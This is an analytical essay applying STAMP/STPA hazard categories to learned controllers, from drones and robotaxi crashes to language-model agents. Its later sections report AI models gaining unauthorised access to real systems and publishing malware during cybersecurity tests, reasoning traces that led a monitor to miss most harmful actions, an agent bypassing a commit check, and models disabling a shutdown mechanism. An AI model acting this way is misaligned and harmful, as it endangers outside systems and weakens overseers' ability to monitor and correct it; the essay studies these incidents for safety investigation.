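| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees instead of one, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights even without wind.

The researchers attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. That describes what the drone did without explaining why. The drone may have learned how it moves in still air and misjudged how far the wind would carry it, which would be a process model flaw. Or it may have allowed for the wind correctly but accepted too little clearance, which would be a control algorithm flaw.

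In still air, the drone got past the single tree every time but sometimes came closer than the 0.25-metre minimum. A wrong estimate of the wind can't explain that. The reward may have given too little weight to clearance, or the drone may have misjudged its distance from the tree. Engineers could add 0.1 metres to every lidar reading and see whether the drone flew closer. This would show whether the measured distance affects its path, but it might not distinguish a drone that consistently misjudged distance from one whose reward gave clearance too little weight.

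RL-STPA includes tests with noisy, blocked and delayed sensors, which would fit well with Thomas's procedure of first asking whether the feedback was correct, but the reported drone tests varied only the wind and the obstacles. Analysts using the method can also group situations by the network's activations and use interpretability tools, but in this study the researchers divided the mission by time and inferred causes from flight paths. They acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have little causal understanding of the network's decisions.

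They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems too generous. They define coming closer than the minimum separation as a hazard, and the drone did so in still air. The 95% figure also appears to come from only 20 flights, one of which failed. A drone with a true failure rate of 20% would do at least that well in about 7% of 20-flight tests.

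Their two repairs correspond roughly to the two possible explanations. They added training at each wind level, 3 million time steps at a time, and they changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They have not yet reported the results. Since they made both changes, an improvement in the drone's overall success rate would not show which change was necessary.

The method has the advantage of finding dangerous conditions without any theory of how the network works. An operator could refuse to fly above a certain wind speed without knowing why the drone fails there. But the claim that learned policies can't be decomposed is too general. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate channels for plans in their Sokoban network, and the drone's training method, like CoinRun's, produces a critic that estimates future reward. If the critic's estimate fell sharply well before a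 collision and the drone flew on regardless, it would be less likely that the drone crashed because it failed to detect the danger.

### Both categories inside the network

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses both categories for a learned controller. It develops a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) from three case studies: a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin study, the lead author met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months.

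Analysts describe a learned agent's process model as a map of its environment and its control algorithm as a reward model. This division is attractive because it separates facts from values, but a reward model only scores outcomes. In an insulin-dosing agent, for example, something else has to choose the dose. Because insulin keeps working for hours, two agents with the same map and reward model could choose different doses if one looked an hour ahead and the other looked six. How far ahead an agent looks is part of its decision logic, but neither the map nor the reward model includes it. Many trained agents also have no explicit map and stop using the reward function after training.

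Rismani and colleagues use the categories differently elsewhere. When they trace a misdiagnosis back through the sepsis system, they classify a training deficiency in the model as an inadequate control algorithm. When they discuss how AI systems change over time, they place a model's learned representations in the process model. Suppose an insulin agent underestimates how much exercise lowers blood sugar because its training data included too few people who exercise. This could be classified as a control algorithm flaw, because a training deficiency caused it, or as a process model flaw, because the resulting representation is false.

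The sepsis model would have been the easiest case in which to separate the two categories. In a linear model, each coefficient represents how strongly one measurement bears on the risk of sepsis, so the coefficients are beliefs. The level of risk that triggers an alarm is a decision rule, and a hospital could change it without changing the coefficients. Rismani and colleagues do emphasise that an analyst faces different demands with an interpretable linear model than with an opaque generative one.

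PHASE is more useful for analyzing what happens around the model. Developers and other stakeholders said they had little insight into, or control over, what models learn, so the researchers drew the system's boundaries around processes that people can influence, such as data collection and use. They also let a component's role change with its setting. For example, a sepsis warning system is an adviser if doctors may ignore its warnings, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on them. The researchers also added loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change faster than its safeguards, such as after retraining.

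### False beliefs about the network

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines an AI controller's process model as its understanding of how the controlled process works, gained from initial and any later training. This definition covers lasting knowledge but omits beliefs about the present state, such as whether an aircraft has landed.

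Barrett and colleagues analyze only human controllers, so they do not apply this definition. The AI is part of the process these people supervise, so the process model consists of their beliefs about the AI. In one scenario, the AI has goals its designers did not intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues label this a "controller process model failure" because the humans assume the AI has the intended goals.

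If the AI were the controller, most analysts would assign its goals to the control algorithm. Those goals are also part of what the supervising humans' process model has to describe, because a controller needs to know the decision logic of the controller below it. Both classifications are legitimate, but they lead to different repairs. Better testing could correct the humans' beliefs about the AI and lead them to switch it off, but it would not change the AI's goals. Testing would prevent harm only if the humans were still able and willing to switch the AI off.

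The same label covers a nearly opposite scenario, in which the AI refuses a command because it correctly recognises that obeying would violate a safety constraint. The humans again have a false process model, but the AI has better information and its refusal serves the intended purpose. Counting process model failures in this analysis would therefore put an AI with dangerous goals in the same group as one that prevented its supervisors' mistake.

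The control algorithm category works better when the decision-makers are human. In one scenario, supervisors know they should take an AI offline but will not, because their organisation depends on it. They make a bad decision despite having correct beliefs. A second scenario is harder to classify. Officials relax a safeguard because there have been no accidents, and wrongly conclude that it was never needed. Barrett and colleagues list this under the control algorithm, although the conclusion is a false belief. Green and colleagues had the same difficulty with drivers of self-parking cars, so the categories can overlap even without a learned controller.

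### How each approach would handle two known flaws

The two faulty braking simulators provide a common test. The table shows how each approach would probably classify them.

| Approach | Pedestrians step out too rarely in training | Collision penalty is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | No listed cause fits well | Training that ignores safety constraints |
| Qi and colleagues | Poor simulation scenarios | Incomplete reward function |
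| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Fails to brake when it should | Fails to brake when it should |
| Rismani and colleagues | Process model or control algorithm | Control algorithm |
| Barrett and colleagues | Supervisors' false belief about what the AI has learned | Supervisors' false belief about the AI's goals |

DeepSTPA separates the flaws most clearly, but only for analysts with access to the simulator and the reward function. RL-STPA needs only the trained network and a way to test it, but it gives the same result for both flaws.

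That matters if developers respond to a failed test by changing the training and testing again. Suppose the real flaw is the small penalty, but the developers make simulated pedestrians step out 15% of the time instead of 10%. The value of driving on falls to −0.15 × 40 = −6, which is worse than the −5 for braking, so the car brakes. It passes the test because an exaggerated belief about pedestrians compensates for the low penalty. If the developers later raise the penalty to 100 and leave the traffic as it is, and the car overestimates every risk by the same 50%, it will brake whenever the true chance of a collision exceeds about 3.3%, instead of the correct threshold of 5%.

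The evidence for choosing among these approaches is thin. Nearly all of it comes from people demonstrating a method they developed or adapted, on one to three cases each. The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI coding agents inside a company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they say that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts work on the same system and comparing their lists.

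Such a comparison could have a known right answer for the two categories. An organiser could train one controller in each faulty simulator, give both to teams that did not know what was wrong, and see which team's repairs still worked after the traffic or the penalty changed. The fertiliser plant study that Leveson rates highly had a similar design.

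## What investigators could tell apart in real accidents and incidents

Investigators of real accidents have no known correct answer to check their conclusions against. They have to work backwards from what the controller recorded and from any experiments they can run on it afterwards. In two crashes of modular self-driving cars, the records show fairly clearly how the software represented the situation and which rule it then applied. Language model agents leave much longer records, largely in plain English, but investigators have found it harder to determine how the agents represented the situation.

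### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

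| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two | None |
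| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software reported no sensor faults and detected her more than five seconds before the impact. In Thomas's procedure this is Class 1, where the controller received adequate input but something went wrong inside it.

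The first error was in predicting the pedestrian's path. For over four seconds, the process model had her position roughly right but her future path wrong. The software discarded its record of where an object had been whenever the object's label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

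The second problem was a rule for emergencies, which the software defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. If it could then still avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the impact.

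Because the record separates the prediction from the rule, we can estimate the effect of fixing each one alone. Suppose the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact and kept its emergency rule. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 47 metres away at that moment, and braking within the limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. There would have been no emergency, so the one-second delay would not have started.

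Suppose Uber had removed only the delay and left the prediction as it was. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping at a steady 7 m/s² takes 19.3²/(2 × 7), or about 27 metres, so the car would still have hit her. Because the braking also had to build up gradually, the impact would have been at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, and only if the software had been set to brake for a collision it couldn't avoid. The police estimated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. A new decision rule might therefore have prevented the crash, but only if it dropped every limit.

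Engineers want this kind of causal separation. Uber later made both repairs. The software now keeps an object's history when its label changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

The control algorithm and the process model still can't be fully separated here. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, so the decision rule depended on an assumption about how often the car's perception was wrong. It also depended on the assumption that the operator would be watching. The data show which labels the software produced, but not why its lidar system kept changing them. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. This finding did not directly concern either software flaw.

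### A side collision that was not one

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then moved forward to pull over with her underneath it. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives the distance as about 20 feet and the speed as 7.7 mph. At a steady 7.7 mph, covering that distance would take about 1.8 seconds.

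After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash. The robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, but then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, which led it to pull over. It also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

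On this account, the main flaw was in the process model. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, and the rule worked as its designers intended for the situation the software had inferred. Better detection of frontal impacts would have been one fix.

But a rule against moving until the software had accounted for everyone it had been tracking could also have kept the car still, and the wrong impact label would then have mattered much less. The software had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier, and after the impact she was out of view of its lidar. An analyst could say that the control algorithm lacked this rule or that the process model lacked her location. As with Mars Polar Lander, the accident supports a repair to either one.

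The recall notice leaves the question open. It describes the defect as a subsystem that may cause the car to pull over when that is not the desired response. This describes an unsafe control action in a particular context but doesn't identify its cause. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from Exponent's analysis and a law firm's report, notes that both excluded safety engineering practices from their scope. They could therefore establish what the car's software had inferred without examining why Cruise had let the car move based on one classification.

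### If the car had been a single network

If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end network, its data could still have included the sensor recordings, the speed and the brake commands, but not the labels and predicted paths. Investigators would have known that the pedestrian was visible and that the car did not brake, but even with more video they could not have told whether the network had failed to predict her path or had predicted it and waited.

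They could learn more by testing the network itself, but only if its developer had kept the exact version that was driving and shared it with them. They could replay the recordings with the bicycle removed, or use a probe to find where the network represents her path and then correct that representation. If the network then braked in time, its decision logic was probably sound.

### Models that took real systems for an exercise

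Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on its own language models. In cybersecurity exercises, it asks a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. In some of these exercises, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes the incidents mainly to a false belief. The models had been misinformed, mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, and followed the exercise's instructions. In STAMP's terms, this is a process model flaw that began with incorrect input.

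In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covers a fourth incident. Its researchers now think they should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

The case that worries the researchers most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. There is good evidence that the model acted on a false belief. In its written reasoning, it treated 72% of what it encountered as part of a simulation and identified only 1% as signs of the real internet. At one point it wrote that the action would not be acceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. The researchers found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading. Many of its training tasks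 had taken place in simulated environments, so it may have learned to expect them.

There is also good evidence of recklessness. The researchers showed each piece of evidence, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to be from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but mostly didn't while working on the task. The share of its answers to follow-up questions that acknowledged possible real-world harm peaked at 88% soon after it committed to the plan, then fell to nearly zero, although the evidence had grown stronger.

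The most informative experiments were replays. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen or written, and let it continue many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If both figures describe the same replays, the model said the target might be real and acted anyway in at least about a third of the replays with the added signs.

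However, the model could have believed that this "might be real" and still considered it very unlikely. When the researchers asked for a probability at one point in the transcript, it answered 5%. At that estimate, a harmful step makes sense only if harming an outsider is less than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as giving up on the exercise. The researchers then asked why it was going ahead despite that risk. It replied that the immediate step was harmless, and lowered its estimate to 1–2%. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of risk 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

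The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded differently to replays.

| Model | Change made in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Little change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the live internet | Never took the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
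| Internal research model | Wrote into its reasoning that the internet was simulated | Backed off in 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged the target in 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Engaged the target in 0% |

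The case of the internal research model comes closest to a pure process model flaw. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later stopped when it recognised a real company. Changing its stated belief changed what it did. But it read the evidence selectively. It counted 31% of the items as signs of a real system, whereas separate copies shown the same items one at a time counted 66%. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone and began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

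In follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 correctly said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. Its false belief was about authorisation. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It could have worked this out earlier, but it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays. The notice and the operator's note don't fully establish that a belief was to blame, because a prohibition both corrects a false belief about permission and gives the model a new instruction to obey.

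A reminder to Mythos 5 that only named systems were in scope had a similar double role. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The reminder was still there to read after those turns, but it had less influence on what the model did next.

### A belief that serves the task

Anthropic's judgement is that the incidents involved both biased reasoning, or reading the evidence to suit the task, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. These sound like a process model flaw and a control algorithm flaw, but, as with the motivated reasoning in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the goal helps to produce the belief. With g standing for the goal, the brake computer's m = U(x) becomes

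m = U(x, g).

An engineer who changed g might therefore find that the beliefs improved without any new evidence.

An Anthropic training experiment suggests that rewards that appear to target a model's decision logic can change how it reads evidence. Anthropic has training tasks that are impossible to complete properly, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left an early set of these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. When it continued training from a midpoint with a wider range of such tasks, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Another model graded 60 runs per version to produce these scores, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

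Repeating the incidents in a safe environment can't fully separate the two flaws. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model said its surroundings were fake in some respect. That belief was true in the simulation, so the runs give little evidence about whether the model would have given it up on the real internet.

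### Is written reasoning good evidence of belief?

Language models of this type write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record that crashed cars don't provide. When researchers inserted a single statement into the internal research model's reasoning saying that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. This shows that written reasoning can control behaviour, although a sentence that researchers insert may have more influence than one the model arrives at itself.

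Mythos 5's written belief changed a great deal while its actions hardly changed. Its answers also depended on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note, so at least some of those answers can't be straightforward reports of a fixed belief. *The MASK Benchmark* relies on neutral questions to establish what a model believes, but these results suggest that the setting of a question can also affect the answer.

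Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into text. The tool produced a description such as "the network is real" for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool sometimes invents things, and the researchers treat the result as only weakly suggestive.

Written reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that supervise a model. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that served as the controller above Mythos 5, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had picked up from the reasoning Mythos 5's false belief that nothing real was at stake.

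METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a related concern in its review of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR doubted that this applied to simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation is a test. The same doubt applies to a thought like "this may be real, but carry on", which is also very simple.

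The text can still help investigators. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, treats written reasoning as a source of hypotheses that they must then test. It calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. The distinction affects which repair will work, because a simple filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, while a model that intends the harm will look for a way around it.

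In one of its examples, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a program, but a check blocked the commit because of errors already in the program. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. If it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised bypassing the check when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. It did cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. The researchers concluded that this was real laziness. They found no attempt to hide it, though they warn that their test for concealment could have missed one.

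The same essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. They were confused about which instruction took priority, and stopped once the instructions made this clear. *Model Incrimination*, which offers six test environments for practising such investigations, also starts from the premise that confusion can produce a concerning action. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in many studies of deception and similar behaviour, researchers read too much into what models do, partly because they include too few causal interventions.

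Testing these methods requires cases where the answer is known, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough way to create them. Researchers give one copy of a model a secret instruction to send money to an account whose name differs by one letter from the right one. They change the spelling throughout the other copy's records, so that it sends the money to the same wrong account by mistake. A good method incriminates the first copy and clears the second.

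### Sorting failures in agent logs

Most failures of language model agents are less dramatic and too numerous to investigate in this much detail, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to classify them from logs. Much of this work is on groups of agents that divide a task between them.

The best-known classification is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived 14 types of failure from 150 logs and released a dataset of more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks. The types fall into three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives unclear roles, communication breakdowns and missing validation as examples.

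Expert raters agreed closely on these types, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agree 94% of the time.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to agents that diagnose faults. Agents disobeyed the task's specification in 11.8% of cases, drifted from the task in 7.4% and approved faulty output in 9.1%. These types describe conduct, and the same conduct can have different causes. An agent might disobey a specification because it misread it, because it falsely believed that a later message had replaced it, or because it understood the specification but gave more weight to finishing quickly. Raters can agree perfectly that an agent disobeyed without knowing which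 of these happened.

Raters watching the two faulty braking cars would all agree on "fails to brake when it should", so kappa would be 1, even though only one of the cars has a false belief. High agreement shows that a category is easy to recognise from the log, which is useful for counting failures, but not that the category corresponds to one mechanism.

Agreement is often lower than Cemri and colleagues achieved. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged whether agents had properly established shared information before relying on it, which is closer to a question about beliefs. Their agreement was only 0.398 (kappa). *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure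 because the causes interact.

### Which agent failed, and when

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours reading the logs to find these errors. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their answers and discussed these until they all agreed.

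The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors, giving it the log all at once, one step at a time, or in halves using a binary search. The table shows its accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original task. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, and people had designed the rest.

| Method | Agent, automatic systems | Step, automatic systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
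|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Averaged over logs with and without the correct answer, reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was the best for finding the step, with 14.2%. On automatic systems, reading the whole log identified the step less often than guessing did. Accuracy for steps fell to nearly zero on the longest logs. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not do consistently better. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are probably out of date.

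An error is decisive if replacing the wrong action with a right one would make the task succeed. That correction works equally well whether the agent had a false belief or chose badly, so the method can identify which agent erred and when, but not which of the two caused the error. Better models won't remove this limitation, because it comes from the definition. To tell the causes apart, the method would have to replace the agent's belief and let the agent choose its own action.

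Even which agent is responsible depends on how the failure is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) places the failure at the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose one agent misreads 12 as 21 at step 3, a second agent assigned to check the figures approves them at step 6, and the group then submits its answer. Correcting step 3 would have saved the task, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition the agent that misread the number is responsible. But failure became inevitable only at step 6, because the checker could still have caught the error, so under the newer definition the checker is responsible, though an engineer might reasonably want to repair both agents.

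*ASCon* (2026) lets a single failure have several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure. It calls the type of failure the "why". Such a label explains a failure only if the repair it suggests works, and a comparison with human labels can't establish that.

Researchers drawing on systems safety have also proposed a framework that sorts the causes of a single incident into three kinds: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as hostile instructions in something the agent reads; and the agent's cognition, such as misunderstanding a request. The cognitive category is the closest to STAMP's distinction between control algorithm and process model, but it presumably includes both false beliefs and bad choices. The framework is more useful as a guide to what developers should keep for investigators, including activity logs, documentation of the system, and details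 of the tools the agent could use.

Anthropic needed to rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points to revise its account of the model, because logs alone would not have been enough. METR could not do this when it examined a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not question it or replay its decisions.

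## Whether logic nobody wrote can have a design flaw

Suppose investigators show that a network's process model was accurate but the network still produced a dangerous action. If a programmer had written the controller, the investigators would next ask how the unsafe rule got into it. Leveson and Thomas list three possible sources: a flawed specification, a flawed implementation and change over time. For a learned controller, "specification" would have to mean the score and data used in training and, for a language model, any written instructions. The three sources can be reinterpreted this way, but some unsafe rules then come from none of them.

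### Three sources of flaw in one braking car

The learned braking controller described earlier loses 5 points for every stop and 100 for every collision. Its car sometimes approaches a person standing at the roadside with a bicycle, far from any crossing. If driving on leads to a collision 10% of the time, the controller loses an average of 10 points by driving on and 5 by braking. It should brake, but suppose that after training it drives on.

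To find the source of the flaw, engineers could compare this unsafe rule with a safe one that differs only in braking for people with bicycles. They would calculate the average score each rule earns in the training situations.

If the unsafe rule scores higher, the flaw is in the developers' specification. Both faulty braking simulators described earlier had this kind of flaw, one in its collision penalty and the other in its simulated traffic. A flawed specification can therefore lead to a misplaced priority or a false belief, so knowing the source of a flaw isn't enough to place it in one of STAMP's two categories.

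If the safe rule scores higher, the implementation is flawed, because training failed to find the better rule. Suppose the penalty and the simulated cyclists are right, but only one training encounter in 1,000 involves a person with a bicycle in such a place. Learning to brake for them would improve the average score by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points. If the developers stop training when a further round gains less than 0.01 points, they may stop before the car has learned to brake.

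Some behaviour that developers would call a training failure is a specification flaw by this test. Suppose the simulator registers a collision only when something touches the front bumper, and the car learns to swerve so that people hit its side. The swerving car earns a better score than a careful one, so running the same training for longer would only make it better at swerving.

The remaining source is change. Suppose these encounters led to a collision only 3% of the time during training, so driving on was the right choice. The city then moves a bus stop to the other side of the road, more people cross there, and the figure rises to 10%. The rule is now unsafe, although none of the weights has changed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives a similar example. The engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed patients would be adults, lying quietly in a doctor's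 office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began using pacemakers in children, so the assumption no longer held.

Leveson's remedy is to record the assumptions behind the original analysis, so engineers can check them when something changes. This is harder for a learned controller. Its developers can record when and where they collected their data, but the 3% figure may not appear in any document, and they may not know that the car's rule depends on it.

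Someone can also change the controller itself. Leveson includes bad modifications by maintainers among the causes of unsafe algorithms, and for a network these would include careless retraining. Leveson and Thomas say that a manufacturer may update an aircraft's software over the internet without involving the pilot or even the airline's maintenance staff. They also ask analysts to consider whether an attacker could have introduced the flaw. With a learned controller, an attacker could do this by tampering with the training data, without touching the program.

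### When neither the score nor the training is at fault

Now suppose the developers have the penalty right. They record a million encounters, chosen at random from the streets where the car will drive, and train until no other rule would score better. On those streets, one encounter in a million involves a person with a bicycle far from a crossing. The probability that the recordings contain no such encounter is

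(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

If no training example distinguishes the safe rule from the unsafe one, both earn exactly the same score. Which one the car learns may then depend on the random weights that training started from. The developers could run the same program twice on the same data and get one car that brakes and another that drives on. The difference can't come from the specification, because it was the same for both cars and both runs achieved the best possible score. If one encounter in a million is with a person for whom the two rules differ, a fleet that has a million encounters a day will meet one such person a day on average.

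| What happened | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Better score in training | Source of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty set to 40 | 4 | 5 | Driving on | Specification |
| Encounters rare, training stopped early | 10 | 5 | Braking | Implementation |
| Risk rose from 3% to 10% after release | 3, later 10 | 5 | Driving on | Change over time |
| No such encounter in the data | Never scored | Never scored | Neither | None fits well |

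The last case resembles goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in training. One could blame the CoinRun researchers' choice of levels, because they put the coin in the same place every time, but the developers here took a fair sample of real streets.

For nearly any failure, someone can name a training example that would have prevented it. If an analyst calls the specification flawed because it should have included people with bicycles, the same reasoning applies to almost every accident, and developers would learn little from it about what to do before the next one.

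Programmers also forget cases, but the program then usually runs a default that a person wrote, which a reviewer can find by reading the code. Nobody chose what a network does in situations its training never covered, and reading the weights will not normally reveal it.

### Placing the flaw in the developers' control loop

One way to handle logic nobody wrote is to look for the flaw in the developers' work instead of in the network. STAMP's control structures are hierarchies, and Leveson looks for the same types of flaw in design and development as in operation. One common flaw, she says, is that safety engineers identify the hazards and necessary constraints but communicate them poorly to the designers and testers. She also says developers' mental models can be wrong, for example when programmers and engineers have different ideas of what the software should do.

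On this view, the network is the controlled process. The training procedure is an automated controller that adjusts the weights and receives the score as feedback. The developers, one level up, choose the score and the data and decide when to release the network. Qi and colleagues draw loops of this kind in DeepSTPA. People wrote or chose everything above the network, so "flawed design" keeps its ordinary meaning there.

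The case that fitted none of the three sources now fits easily. The developers' unsafe control action was to release a car that does not brake for people with bicycles. They believed it would brake for everyone, and no test had shown otherwise. This is a process model flaw caused by missing feedback, so the search for a flaw in the algorithm leads to the developers' false belief.

More random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If the car handles 3 million randomly chosen encounters without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million encounters, because a car that failed once in a million would get through all 3 million only about 5% (e⁻³) of the time. At a million encounters a day, the fleet could still average almost one failure a day.

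STPA offers a better way to choose the tests. In its third step, analysts list the contexts where failing to brake would be dangerous, and Leveson and Thomas suggest using the results to define test cases. An analyst who wrote "does not brake when a person may enter the road away from a crossing" would have reason to stage that encounter in a test, even if it rarely occurs in traffic. Someone has to think of the context, but they don't need to know how the network makes its decisions.

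This position is much less helpful once a test has failed. The developers know not to release the car, but not what to change inside it. They will probably add examples and retrain, and one error can then hide another, as in the earlier braking simulators. A hospital or taxi company that buys a trained controller usually can't even change the score or the data, so it needs remedies it can apply itself.

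### Giving up the category

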